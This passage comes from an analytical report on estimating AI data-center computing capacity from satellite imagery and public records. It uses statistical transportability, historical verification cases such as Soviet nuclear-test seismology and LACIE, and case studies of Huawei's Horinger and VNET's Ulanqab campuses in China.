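Statisticians call such a change in the mix covariate shift and correct for it by reweighting. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives a medical example. Researchers measure a treatment's effect on each age group in Los Angeles and want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. They take the effect measured for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population.

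Reweighting makes the result less certain because it relies more heavily on types of site that the analyst has seldom tested. In the example, the standard error of the success rate rises from about 5 percentage points at home to 11 abroad, because ten sites determine most of the new figure. Reweighting also requires at least a few tested sites of every type that exists abroad. If the analyst had never tested a site with hidden cooling, they would have no success rate for that type to reweight.

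### When the relationship differs

Reweighting doesn't help if the same equipment corresponds to a different amount of power abroad. If a foreign manufacturer's chillers have the usual number of fans but remove 30% less heat than the American chillers used to fit the formula, the formula will overestimate the capacity of each one by 43%. To correct this, the analyst needs local data, such as the manufacturer's specifications or the true capacity of a few foreign sites.

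A changed relationship is easy to mistake for a changed mix. In a second version of the medical example, the researchers in Los Angeles record people's language skills instead of their age. Language skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it tends to rise with age, and age does affect the response. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills at a younger age, a New Yorker and a Los Angeles resident with equal skills will usually differ in age and therefore respond differently. The effect measured at each skill level in Los Angeles is then wrong for New York, and weighting by New Yorkers' skills doesn't correct it.

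A building's opening date is similarly used to infer which chips it contains. An American data center that opened in mid-2025 probably contains recent Nvidia GPUs, but in a country that gets new chips a year later, a building of the same age contains older ones. Grouping the tested sites by opening date and reweighting them would still assume that buildings abroad contain the same chips as American buildings of the same age.

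The data alone may not show which problem an analyst has. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that language skills could differ between the cities because the residents differ in age or because they learn differently. If nobody recorded age, both explanations fit the data but call for different corrections, and the analyst needs to know what causes the difference to choose between them.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram to make that knowledge explicit. Arrows show which quantities affect which, and the researcher marks each place where the two populations might work differently. By leaving a part unmarked, the researcher claims that it works the same way in both. If every part is marked, results from the first population are no help, and the researcher needs data from the second. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013)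 gives a procedure for deciding, when only some parts are marked, whether the unmarked parts are enough to carry the results over.

In a diagram for AI clusters, the step from electricity to heat could stay unmarked, because servers turn power into heat in the same way everywhere. The type of chip and the speed of construction would need marks, because both can differ between countries. Epoch's 150-day rule for opening dates depends on the speed of construction.

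The theory deals mainly with carrying the results of experiments to a new population, although Pearl and Bareinboim say it can also help transfer statistical findings between observational studies. Error rates for data centers are findings of the second kind. The paper's most useful lesson for them is probably that researchers should state the assumption that would make a transfer valid. Researchers prefer to list what might go wrong, which looks prudent and invites less criticism. But a claim that a certain chiller removes as much heat in both countries can be checked and found false, unlike a warning that foreign sites may differ.

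### Sites that analysts can find

The sites with disclosed figures aren't a random sample, even of American data centers. Epoch AI gives priority to the data centers with the most computing capacity. It warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to significant computing capacity. The sites whose owners have also published chip counts or power figures are a smaller, even better-known group.

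Epoch estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The missing capacity is therefore about 1.2 times as large as the capacity in the database, but could be from 0.3 to 2.3 times as large.

Listed sites hold 45% of the world's capacity, which limits what their success rate can show about all sites. If the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 for 80% of the listed capacity, they succeed for 36% of the world's total. They could succeed for all or none of the unlisted 55%, so without further assumptions the worldwide success rate could be anywhere between 36% and 91%. The true rate is unlikely to be at either end, but small and obscure sites probably have fewer permits, images and owner statements to work from, which suggests a rate below 80%.

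Epoch calculated its 45% coverage by comparing the sites it lists with its estimate of the chips sold worldwide. Dividing the listed total by 0.45 to correct for missing sites therefore gives back the sales estimate, not a second measurement of the total. The 45% is a worldwide figure and doesn't apply to any particular country. Epoch includes smaller sites outside the United States to make its coverage more balanced, so the foreign sites in its database may also be smaller on average than the American ones.

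### An error budget for one site and for ten

Even if Epoch's factor of 1.4 for IT power held perfectly abroad, the number of working accelerators would be less certain than the power. The error budget below combines the uncertainties from each step, adding a factor of 1.5 for the type of chip and 1.3 for occupancy, the share of available power that goes to installed accelerators. These two factors are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. All three factors are bounds that 80% of errors stay within.

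If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the analyst takes the logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds the squares and takes the square root.

| Step | Factor at 80% | Natural logarithm | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.4 | 0.336 | 0.113 |
| Type of chip | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.164 |
| Occupancy | 1.3 | 0.262 | 0.069 |
| All three | 1.8 | 0.589 | 0.346 |

The combined factor is about 1.8, so an estimate of 100,000 H100e would have an 80% range of 56,000 to 180,000. Multiplying the three factors would give 2.7, but that would be right only if all the errors always matched in direction and size. Uncertainty about the chip type contributes most. Knowing the type for certain would reduce the combined factor to 1.5, while knowing the power exactly would reduce it only to 1.6.

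A building can't be more than 100% full, so the range for occupancy can't be symmetrical around 100%. With a best guess of 77% full, a factor of 1.3 gives a range of 59% to 100%, which stays within that limit.

A factor of 1.8 would often be too wide to settle an accusation. In the imaginary agreement described earlier, clusters may not exceed 100,000 H100e, and a satellite-based estimate puts one at 130,000. If the analyst has no other information about the cluster's size, the chance that it exceeds the limit is about 72%. The estimate would have to be 213,000 for that chance to reach 95%.

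A shared bias limits how accurate a total can be. The next table gives the 80% factor for the total computing capacity of several sites of equal size. In the last column, the analyst makes the same mistake about the chip type at every site, while the other errors remain independent.

| Number of sites | All errors independent | Same chip error at every site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
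| 100 | 1.06 | 1.5 |

When sites share the same chip error, going from ten sites to a hundred improves the estimate almost not at all. This is the more realistic case for a country whose data centers mostly use one domestic chip, since an analyst who misjudges that chip will misjudge it at every site that uses it.

### Wheat in the Soviet Union

In the 1970s NASA and other US agencies faced this problem in the Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE), which combined Landsat satellite images with weather and climate data to forecast foreign wheat harvests. They could check the method on American wheat before relying on it for the Soviet Union.

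*Crop Forecasting by Satellite*, a 1978 report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes mixed results. In the experiment's second phase, forecasts were accurate for winter wheat on the Great Plains but not for spring wheat or for Canada. The estimate for the Soviet Union was close to actual production, so at first sight the method seems to have worked better in a distant, secretive country than in a neighboring one.

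But the Soviet estimate was right partly by luck. Production is the area of wheat multiplied by the yield per hectare, and GAO reports that the errors in area and yield offset each other. For example, if an analyst estimates the area 20% too low and the yield 25% too high, the total is exactly right. The total would be wrong if only one of these errors changed, as might happen the next year or in another country. The offsetting errors were found because someone had compared the area and yield, as well as the total, with the true figures.

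Errors can also cancel out when an analyst estimates the number of chips. Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and 50,000 chips that account for 2 kW each. An analyst who estimates 125 MW and 2.5 kW per chip will also get 50,000. If the analyst makes the same error in power at a site where the chip type is public, the count will be 25% too high. A correct chip count at one site is therefore weak evidence that the error rate will hold in another country, unless the power and chip type were also correct.

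LACIE also shows that national borders are a poor guide to where an error rate stops holding. Even within the United States, its estimates were less accurate for spring wheat than for winter wheat. For data centers, the error rate might similarly differ between buildings with visible fans and Amazon's standard buildings, even when both are in the same state.

### Soviet nuclear tests measured by Nevada's rock

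The clearest case of a relationship that held in one country but not another comes from arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. To check Soviet compliance, American seismologists calculated each explosion's magnitude from its seismic waves, then converted the magnitude into a yield, the energy released.

The United States had declassified the yields of enough of its own nuclear tests to establish how seismic magnitude relates to yield at its Nevada site (Evernden and Marsh, 1987). *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988), a study for Congress, explains why applying that relationship to Soviet tests overestimates their yields. The rock deep below Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy in the seismic waves. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan,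 lies on cold, old rock that transmits the waves well, so an explosion there produces a larger magnitude than an equally powerful one in Nevada.

Seismologists have since fitted a separate relationship for each site, with the yield in kilotons:

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

The first formula gives a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan a magnitude of 6.08, which the second formula converts to about 470 kilotons. Without a correction for geology, a test exactly at the limit would appear to be about three times the limit, even though the magnitude was accurate. Reweighting the Nevada tests couldn't have fixed this, because none of them took place in rock like Kazakhstan's.

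The size of the correction became a political question. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations of the treaty. The same year, *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (Sykes, 1987) argued that Soviet yields had generally been overestimated. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. This is normal when a country tests right at the limit, because random error puts about half of the estimates for such tests above it. Statistical studies concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

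These sources aren't entirely independent. Sykes sat on the advisory panel for the congressional study, which Gregory van der Vink directed. Van der Vink and Paine later argued that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and called it a fatal flaw. Other evidence comes from outside this group. In the early 1990s Russia announced information about the yields of past tests. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports a remarkably good fit between those yields and a new relationship for the Kazakhstan site, based on readings from a fixed network of stations around the world.

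Seismologists had detected the bias long before Russia released those figures, partly by comparing the usual waves, which pass through the deep rock, with others that travel along the surface. Measuring the bias well took cooperation, and the study recommended calibrating the Soviet site with explosions whose yields were known independently. Engineers could measure such a yield with CORRTEX, an American technique that uses an electrical cable lowered into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers calculate the yield from the wave's speed. The two countries later let each other make close-range measurements of one test, and ratified the treaty in 1990 with a new protocol on verification.

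The study puts figures on what calibration could achieve. Each is the factor that 95% of errors stay within.

| Method of estimating Soviet yields | Factor at 95% |
|---|---|
| Procedures in use in the 1980s | 2 |
| Several types of seismic wave combined | About 1.5 |
| Several types combined, with a calibrated site | About 1.3 |

Epoch's error factor of 1.4 at 80% confidence corresponds to about 1.7 at 95% if the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale. On paper, that is more accurate than the seismic procedures of the 1980s, but it comes mainly from American sites, much as the seismic relationship came from Nevada.

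Combining methods can't replace calibration. By the study's calculation, three independent methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 are together accurate to a factor of 1.5, but combining them reduces only random error. If all three assume the wrong geology, their average will be wrong too. Likewise, agreement between estimates based on cooling, floor area and substations at a foreign site would not reveal an error in an assumption that all three share.

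Calibration doesn't require many sites. Suppose an analyst's power estimates in some country all share an unknown bias, and each also has a random error that falls within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. One local site with disclosed power would determine the bias to within a factor of 1.4 with the same confidence, and four sites would determine it to within about 1.2. The satellite estimates of turbine exhaust at Colossus 2 relied on this kind of correction, measured at seven American power plants. The four sites would have to resemble the country's other sites, though, or the correction might not apply to those others.

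The study also argues that a government can't exploit random error to cheat, because it can't predict which way the error will go. Each extra test above the limit makes it more likely that at least one will look like a clear violation. This argument is weaker for data centers, because a second image of the same building, read with the same model, mostly repeats the first error. An owner who learns that analysts always underestimate a certain cooling design can also build more of it.

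### Power plants in India and Türkiye

Climate TRACE, a coalition that tracks greenhouse gas emissions, recently tested directly whether error rates transfer between countries. It uses satellite images of power plants' vapor plumes to estimate how hard the plants are running. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024) describes the method. The researchers trained machine-learning models on plants in the United States, Europe and Australia that report their output at least hourly. The models use images of the white plumes above large cooling towers and above chimneys with wet desulfurization, which removes sulfur from the exhaust and leaves it full of water vapor.

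The researchers then compared the estimates with official figures, including those from two countries that were not in the training data. The table gives errors in the annual capacity factor, which is a plant's actual output as a share of its maximum. For the three training regions, the researchers tested the models only on plants left out of that round of training.

| Region | Plants | Used for training? | Root mean squared error | Average error |
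|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78 | Yes | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Europe | 59 | Yes | 0.12 | +0.04 |
| Australia | 7 | Yes | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| India | 50 | No | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Türkiye | 8 | No | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The method worked well in India, where its error was smaller than in the United States. Its error was also below the 0.20 of a simple alternative, which assumes that every plant runs at the national average for its fuel. In Australia, the models did slightly worse than that alternative, although the training data included Australian plants. There were only seven of these, so the models had learned mostly from plants in America and Europe.

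Türkiye's average error was zero only because large errors in both directions canceled out. The worst results came from three plants with wet desulfurization, where the models underestimated the capacity factor from single images by an average of 0.30 to 0.41. These plants ran at about 80% of capacity, while comparable plants in the training data averaged about 40% in Europe and 50% in the United States.

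Part of the problem may therefore be a different mix of plants, with too few in the training data that run hard. But an analyst can't fix this by reweighting without knowing how many Turkish plants run hard, which is what the models are meant to estimate. The researchers also mention causes that would change the relationship between plumes and output. Plumes are fainter in hot, dry weather, and some plants may not always run their desulfurization equipment. The satellites pass in the morning, so the models may have learned how a plant's morning output relates to its monthly average in America and Europe, and that relationship could be different elsewhere. Three plants are too few to tell these explanations apart.

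The Indian results look less reassuring for total output. The models underestimated annual generation by an average of 1.38 terawatt-hours per plant, with a root mean squared error of 2.12 terawatt-hours. Over 50 plants, the average underestimate adds up to 69 terawatt-hours a year, about what 8 GW of power plants would produce running continuously. The remaining errors, if independent, would add only about 11 terawatt-hours. A model that ranks individual plants reasonably well can therefore be far off on a country's total.

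The researchers could find these errors in both countries only because the government publishes plant-level output, daily in India and hourly in Türkiye. They have applied the method to 1,042 plants in 41 countries, including several in China, but had annual output figures for only 236 plants in 17 countries. An error like the one at the three Turkish plants could go unnoticed where no such figures exist.

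## Applying the method to data centers in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI accelerators, the Ascend series, and installs some of them at its own campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100e, about 7% of Colossus 2. They used the same cooling model as for the American sites. Unlike SpaceX, Huawei hasn't filed a chip count with a securities regulator, so nobody can check the estimated total against a disclosed one. The individual inputs can still be examined, and the US evidence supports some much better than others.

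### From cooling towers to 81,000 H100e

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In a satellite image from August 18, 2026, the roofs in the South zone carry many cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, while those in the North zone have few or none. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so the analysts concluded that the North zone probably doesn't house powerful AI chips, and excluded it. Four apparently finished buildings remained, two in the South and two in the West. By Epoch's model, their cooling equipment could support 286 MW of IT power.

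Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 170 MW. Epoch multiplied each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the surrounding development zone, which lowers the total from 286 MW to about 216 MW. It then left out 46 MW for a building that hadn't started operating. The 170 MW is an estimate for the occupied racks in three buildings, whereas Epoch's 824 MW for Abilene assumes that the buildings are full.

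To estimate chip counts from power, the analysts based the chip mix on what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. This gave them about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which works out to 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C has 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100, a figure unrelated to the 76% occupancy rate.

| Input | Value | Observed, disclosed or assumed? |
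|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Enough for 286 MW of IT power | Units observed; capacity calculated with Epoch's model |
| No AI chips in the North zone | 0 MW | Assumed, because little cooling is visible |
| Three buildings operating | By August 18, 2026 | Moving fans and vapor observed; the load is assumed |
| Building 2 complete | About September 23, 2026 | Disclosed by the local government |
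| Time to install servers in Building 2 | Three months | Assumed |
| Rack occupancy | 76% | Reported for the whole zone; assumed for Huawei's buildings |
| Chip type | 910C, with some 910B | Assumed from estimated sales and a four-month delay |
| Speed of a 910C | 0.76 H100e | Derived from Huawei's disclosures |

The occupancy rate is one of the weaker inputs. The development zone, the Horinger New Area, has 62 data-center projects at various stages, including complexes for China Mobile and two large banks, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). A bank may fill its racks at a very different pace from a chip designer such as Huawei. Huawei's three operating buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if full and about 53,000 if half full.

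A data center can also be full of chips that are often idle. Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, estimated that GPUs in Chinese computing centers are busy less than 30% of the time on average. Such low use would reduce the work the chips do, but not the installed computing capacity.

Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. On a logarithmic scale, this is a factor of about 1.7 at 80% confidence, close to the 1.8 in the illustrative error budget. The range is too wide to establish whether Horinger would comply with a hypothetical cap of 100,000 H100e, since there is roughly a one in four chance that the site exceeds it. The range is narrow enough for the comparison with Colossus 2, because even 141,000 H100e is only 13% of Epoch's figure for that site for June 2026.

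### Moving fans and a completion notice

The evidence that the buildings are operating comes from a handful of images. In June 2025, some fans on Building 1 showed the colored fringes that moving blades produce, and an image from March 2026 appears to show water vapor above the building's towers. Building 4 had moving fans and parked cars in May 2026, and Building 5 had moving fans in August.

These signs are as ambiguous in Inner Mongolia as in Texas. An infrared drone gave better evidence at Meta's Prometheus site, but a foreign analyst may not be able to fly one over Huawei's campus. In its timeline, Epoch assumes for convenience that each building goes from zero to 76% of its capacity on a single day.

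A local government announced that Building 2 had completed its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch treated this as the end of construction and allowed three months to install the servers, which gives December 22. Epoch's usual 150-day rule would give February 20, 2027, and that rule produced dates that were too early at several American sites.

Other evidence from China suggests that three months could be far too short. GDS, a Chinese data-center landlord, told investors that its customers take 12 months on average to move in, according to MarketBeat's *GDS Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Huawei may be faster because it is filling its own building with its own chips. But Building 4 on the same campus was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, and Epoch estimates that it began operating in May 2026, more than 14 months later.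 Building 2's start date matters for any forecast because the building accounts for 22% of the 104,000 H100e that Epoch projects for the end of the year.

Unlike an American air permit, the completion notice gives only a date and nothing from which to estimate the building's power.

Some Chinese approvals reveal the type of chip planned for a data center, which few American permits would. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report on projects that local authorities had authorized, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. Their developers planned to install more than 115,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation. But US rules restrict the export of those chips to China, so the plans show what the developers hoped to obtain, not what they installed.

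### An unknown tenant at Ulanqab

VNET, a Chinese landlord listed on Nasdaq, has a larger campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) assigns 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e to its four operating buildings, about 1.5 times Horinger's computing capacity. The evidence for this estimate is weaker. Epoch labels ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the "speculative" owner and user of the chips, and assumes that they are all 910Cs. That assumption is safer at Horinger, because Huawei probably would not have installed a competitor's chips there, while a tenant of VNET could have installed whatever chips it managed to buy.

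The opening dates at Ulanqab are also assumptions. For each of the four buildings, Epoch added three months to the date when the structure looked complete. In its timeline, Epoch doesn't mention any moving fans, vapor or parked cars that would confirm those dates.

VNET's accounts allow a check that isn't possible for Huawei. In its second-quarter results, VNET (2026) reported that customers were using 744 MW of its wholesale capacity on June 30, 2026, up from 511 MW a year earlier, a company-wide increase of 233 MW. Over the same period, Epoch's estimate for Ulanqab alone rose from zero to 221 MW. If both figures count IT power, that campus would account for 95% of the company's net growth.

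That is possible, especially if customers left other sites, but it leaves little room for growth elsewhere. VNET's capacity in service grew by 333 MW in the same year, so the finished buildings are much easier to reconcile with its accounts than the working chips are. Epoch may have dated the chips too early, or some racks may still be empty. Across the company, customers used 74% of the available capacity in June and, according to VNET's third-quarter results (2026), 71% in September. If 74% applied at Ulanqab and Epoch's 221 MW is the capacity of the buildings when full, the estimate would fall to 163 MW and about 91,000 H100e.

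Chip production is a second reason for doubt. At 0.76 H100e each, the campus would need about 162,000 910Cs, all running by December 1, 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's 2025 production of that chip at 653,000. Assuming steady production and the four-month delay used for Horinger, only about 380,000 would have been available in time, and this one campus would have taken more than two fifths of them. A very large customer such as ByteDance could have taken that share, but it is only speculation that ByteDance is the tenant.

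### Which steps carry over

The step from electricity to heat should carry over completely, but climate changes how much heat a given cooling tower can remove. Towers work better in cool, dry air, and the Horinger area averages 6.7 °C, so a formula based on standard ratings might underestimate their capacity there. The operator must still plan for hot summer days, which limits this effect.

Equipment can be identified in the same way in China if Chinese cooling units look and perform like those in Epoch's product data. Cottier and Bye could recognize the cooling towers and chillers at Horinger, but the South zone has both types on one roof, the combination that made Colossus 1 hard to estimate. If a Chinese chiller's capacity per fan differs from that of the models in Epoch's data, it could also bias the estimates for every building that uses it. Product specifications from Chinese manufacturers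 would be enough to test this without access to the campus.

Spare cooling could make the estimate too high. At Google's site in Omaha, Epoch's estimate of IT power is only about 41% of what the cooling towers could support. If Huawei installed the same proportion of spare cooling at Horinger, the estimate there would fall from 286 MW to about 118 MW, even with every rack occupied.

Huawei's electrical equipment suggests that IT power is well above 118 MW. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch compared its cooling estimate with a substation capacity of 304 MW and backup generators of 230 MW. If both figures are facility power for the same four buildings, they correspond to between 164 and 253 MW of IT power, depending on which figure the analyst uses and whether the peak PUE is 1.2 or 1.4. That range is below the cooling estimate of 286 MW, which may therefore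 be somewhat high. If the two figures are already IT power, the cooling estimate falls between them.

The substation check won't be available everywhere, because many Chinese substations are indoors and analysts have no public utility filings to consult instead. Visiting a site sometimes reveals more. In Horinger, ABC Color's reporter saw workers building a 220-kilovolt substation for China Mobile's nearby data center. The voltage limits what kind of equipment the substation could contain but doesn't give its capacity in megawatts.

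Permits and company filings are the records that are least usable when the method is applied to China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The largest tenant files no annual report with US regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, has mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities totaling over 24 GW, so analysts who read Chinese sources can find plenty of information, though more about the buildings than about the accelerators inside.

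### The same megawatts, fewer H100e

Even a perfect power estimate would leave computing capacity very uncertain, because Ascend chips perform much less computation per watt than recent Nvidia chips. The table uses Epoch AI's figures. The figures for Building 6 at Horinger are the increase Epoch projects when the building opens in 2028.

| Site | Main accelerators | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
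|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Nvidia GB200 generation | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,237 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100 and H200, some GB200 | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e | 812 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Ascend 910C (assumed) | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 557 |
| Horinger, operating buildings | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 476 |
| Horinger, Building 6 | Ascend 950DT (assumed) | 135 MW | 37,000 H100e | 274 |

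An analyst who measured Horinger's power correctly but applied Abilene's ratio would report 210,000 H100e, 2.6 times Epoch's estimate. That error is larger than any Epoch reports for its tuned cooling model. Assuming the site used H100s would give about 124,000 H100e, 53% above Epoch's estimate. An analyst could just as easily underestimate a cluster. If the tenant at Ulanqab had obtained GB200-generation chips, the campus would have about 273,000 H100e instead of 123,000.

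The US tests provide little evidence of how often analysts misidentify chips, because the companies at Colossus and Abilene named theirs. The methods that worked there for estimating power can't show which chips a data center uses, because an Nvidia server and a Huawei server that draw the same power need the same cooling.

An analyst also needs to know which Huawei chip a building contains. The Ascend 950DT is newer than the 910C, but Epoch AI puts its peak 8-bit speed at only about half that of an H100. Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon that do the computing from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. Epoch assumes 76,000 of these chips at Building 6, 76% of a reported capacity of 100,000, with projected power of 1.8 kW per chip. If Huawei installed 910Cs instead, the same power would provide about 65,000 H100e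 rather than 37,000. An analyst who assumed that newer chips are always more efficient would adjust the estimate in the wrong direction, at least for 8-bit work. H100e doesn't count the 950DT's ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers at twice the speed.

Epoch's own figures for the 910C are slightly inconsistent. Ulanqab has about 15% more H100e per megawatt than the two newest operating buildings at Horinger, although Epoch assumes the same chip in all of them. The implied IT power is 1.36 kW per chip at Ulanqab and 1.57 kW at Horinger. VNET's tenant at Ulanqab may use a more efficient server, but Epoch can't name the tenant, so it is unlikely to have learned this from them. The difference more likely reflects the analysts' assumptions, and it gives a fair idea of how uncertain estimates of an Ascend server's power are outside China.

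### Owners who want to mislead

Some American owners exaggerated, as Musk did about Colossus 2, but no owner in the tests at Colossus, Abilene and Omaha was trying to mislead observers with the equipment itself. Investors and regulators would have punished a false filing, and the owners had little to gain from deceiving people who study satellite images.

A government that is hiding a violation of an agreement has a great deal to gain from deceiving observers. The US error rates don't apply to such a case, because none of the tests involved a deceptive owner, so they can't set a lower bound on the method's success rate against one. Widening the range from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2 would allow for larger honest mistakes, but deception could cause errors larger than any chosen factor.

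Deception also weakens the case for trusting an estimate when different methods give similar results. If an analyst estimates a site's power from its cooling, its substation and its floor area, unintentional errors in the three estimates will partly cancel, but deception can bias several of them in the same direction. Deception is also unlikely to be spread evenly across a country's data centers, because owners have the most reason to deceive at the sites that matter most. A method could be accurate at 95% of a country's sites and still fail at the only one that breaks the agreement.

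*How to Catch a GPU* makes a similar separation, first examining how small a facility each detection method can find and then considering a state that actively conceals one. According to the paper, hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities.

None of this is evidence of deception at Horinger. Huawei announced the project, officials held a ceremony when land clearing began, and the local government publishes progress notices. Sites whose owners want attention are the easiest to estimate, in both China and Tennessee. An exact estimate for Horinger would support the cooling model in Inner Mongolia, but it would not show whether the method works on a site that China wanted to keep secret.

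### Planned chips and installed chips

Chinese companies have announced or planned much larger clusters than those Epoch can identify. In the best-known plan, the AI developer DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode. At half an H100 each, the chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, as much as Epoch currently estimates for Horinger.

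But the chips aren't there yet. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, citing people familiar with the project rather than DeepSeek, reports that the site in Ulanqab could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. The order would be for about 160,000 950DTs, half of the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's allocation is roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. If the transcript is genuine, counting the planned chips as installed would overstate the company's Huawei hardware by about a factor of ten.

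Other announcements describe finished buildings, which makes them easier to mistake for working clusters. The energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab on August 6, 2026. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) describes it as able to support a million GPUs, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. The AI developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center filled only with Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to the Bloomberg source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. At Horinger's 1.5 kW per chip, 1 GW of IT power would run about 670,000 accelerators. If the 1 GW is facility power and the peak PUE is 1.4, it would run about 480,000.

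If all three were counted as installed, the total would be at least 1.6 million accelerators. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and after a four-month delay, roughly that many could have been running by August. The three projects would therefore need more chips than the country's main supplier had sold, leaving none for Horinger or anyone else. Some of the chips could come from other Chinese manufacturers, but more likely Envision's million is the number of GPUs that would fit and Z.ai's gigawatt is the size of the building.

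### Production and imports as a ceiling

The same comparison works for estimates from satellite images. The number of accelerators at all sites in China can't exceed the number Chinese companies produced, plus imports, minus exports and chips in storage. If the site estimates add up to more than that, at least one is too high or the supply total is too low. This check doesn't depend on what a building looks like from above, so an owner who misleads analysts about one site doesn't necessarily defeat it.

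Total 910C sales set only a very loose ceiling on the estimate for a single site. Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger had used 11% of all 910Cs sold, and present this as a sign that their estimate is plausible, but the estimate could be eight times too high and still fall below total sales. The test becomes stricter as analysts add sites. Horinger and Ulanqab together would hold about 267,000 910Cs, or 29% of those sold by March, and Cottier and Bye name Huawei's campus in Wuhu as another site that may match Horinger.

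The supply totals are also estimates, and they have been badly wrong. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND estimates that their combined computing capacity equals that of about 1 million H100s. An analyst who had counted only chips made in China would have set the ceiling far too low and rejected correct site estimates. Because each 910C contains two dies, treating 3 million dies as 3 million 910Cs would double the total.

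SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei made 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. For 2026, Epoch expects 1.5 million chips, equivalent in total to 880,000 H100s. Its median matches what Huawei expects, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch based the estimate on the supply of memory, including stockpiled and smuggled parts that would not appear in official records.

Legal imports should add little from now on. Nvidia said in its annual filing that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Smuggled chips don't appear in such filings, so the ceiling needs a separate allowance for them.

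Official figures for the area also limit how large any one campus can be. According to ABC Color, official documents list 146,000 petaflops of AI computing for the whole Horinger New Area, where a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second. Epoch's estimate for Huawei's campus alone is equivalent to 160,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision, 10% more than the official total for every data center in the area. Either Epoch's estimate is too high or, more likely, the officials count 16-bit operations, which these chips perform at about half the speed. At 16-bit precision, Huawei's campus would account for 80,000 petaflops, or 55% of the area's total.

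If the officials do count 16-bit operations, an analyst can use their figure to catch a mistake about chip type. At Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power, Horinger's 170 MW would come to about 208,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, 42% above the official total. A smaller error, such as assuming H100s, would not be detectable this way. The figure also comes from local officials, who may prefer a large number, and an inflated total would make overestimates harder to catch. But an analyst would learn more by asking them which precision they used and which sites they included than from another satellite image.

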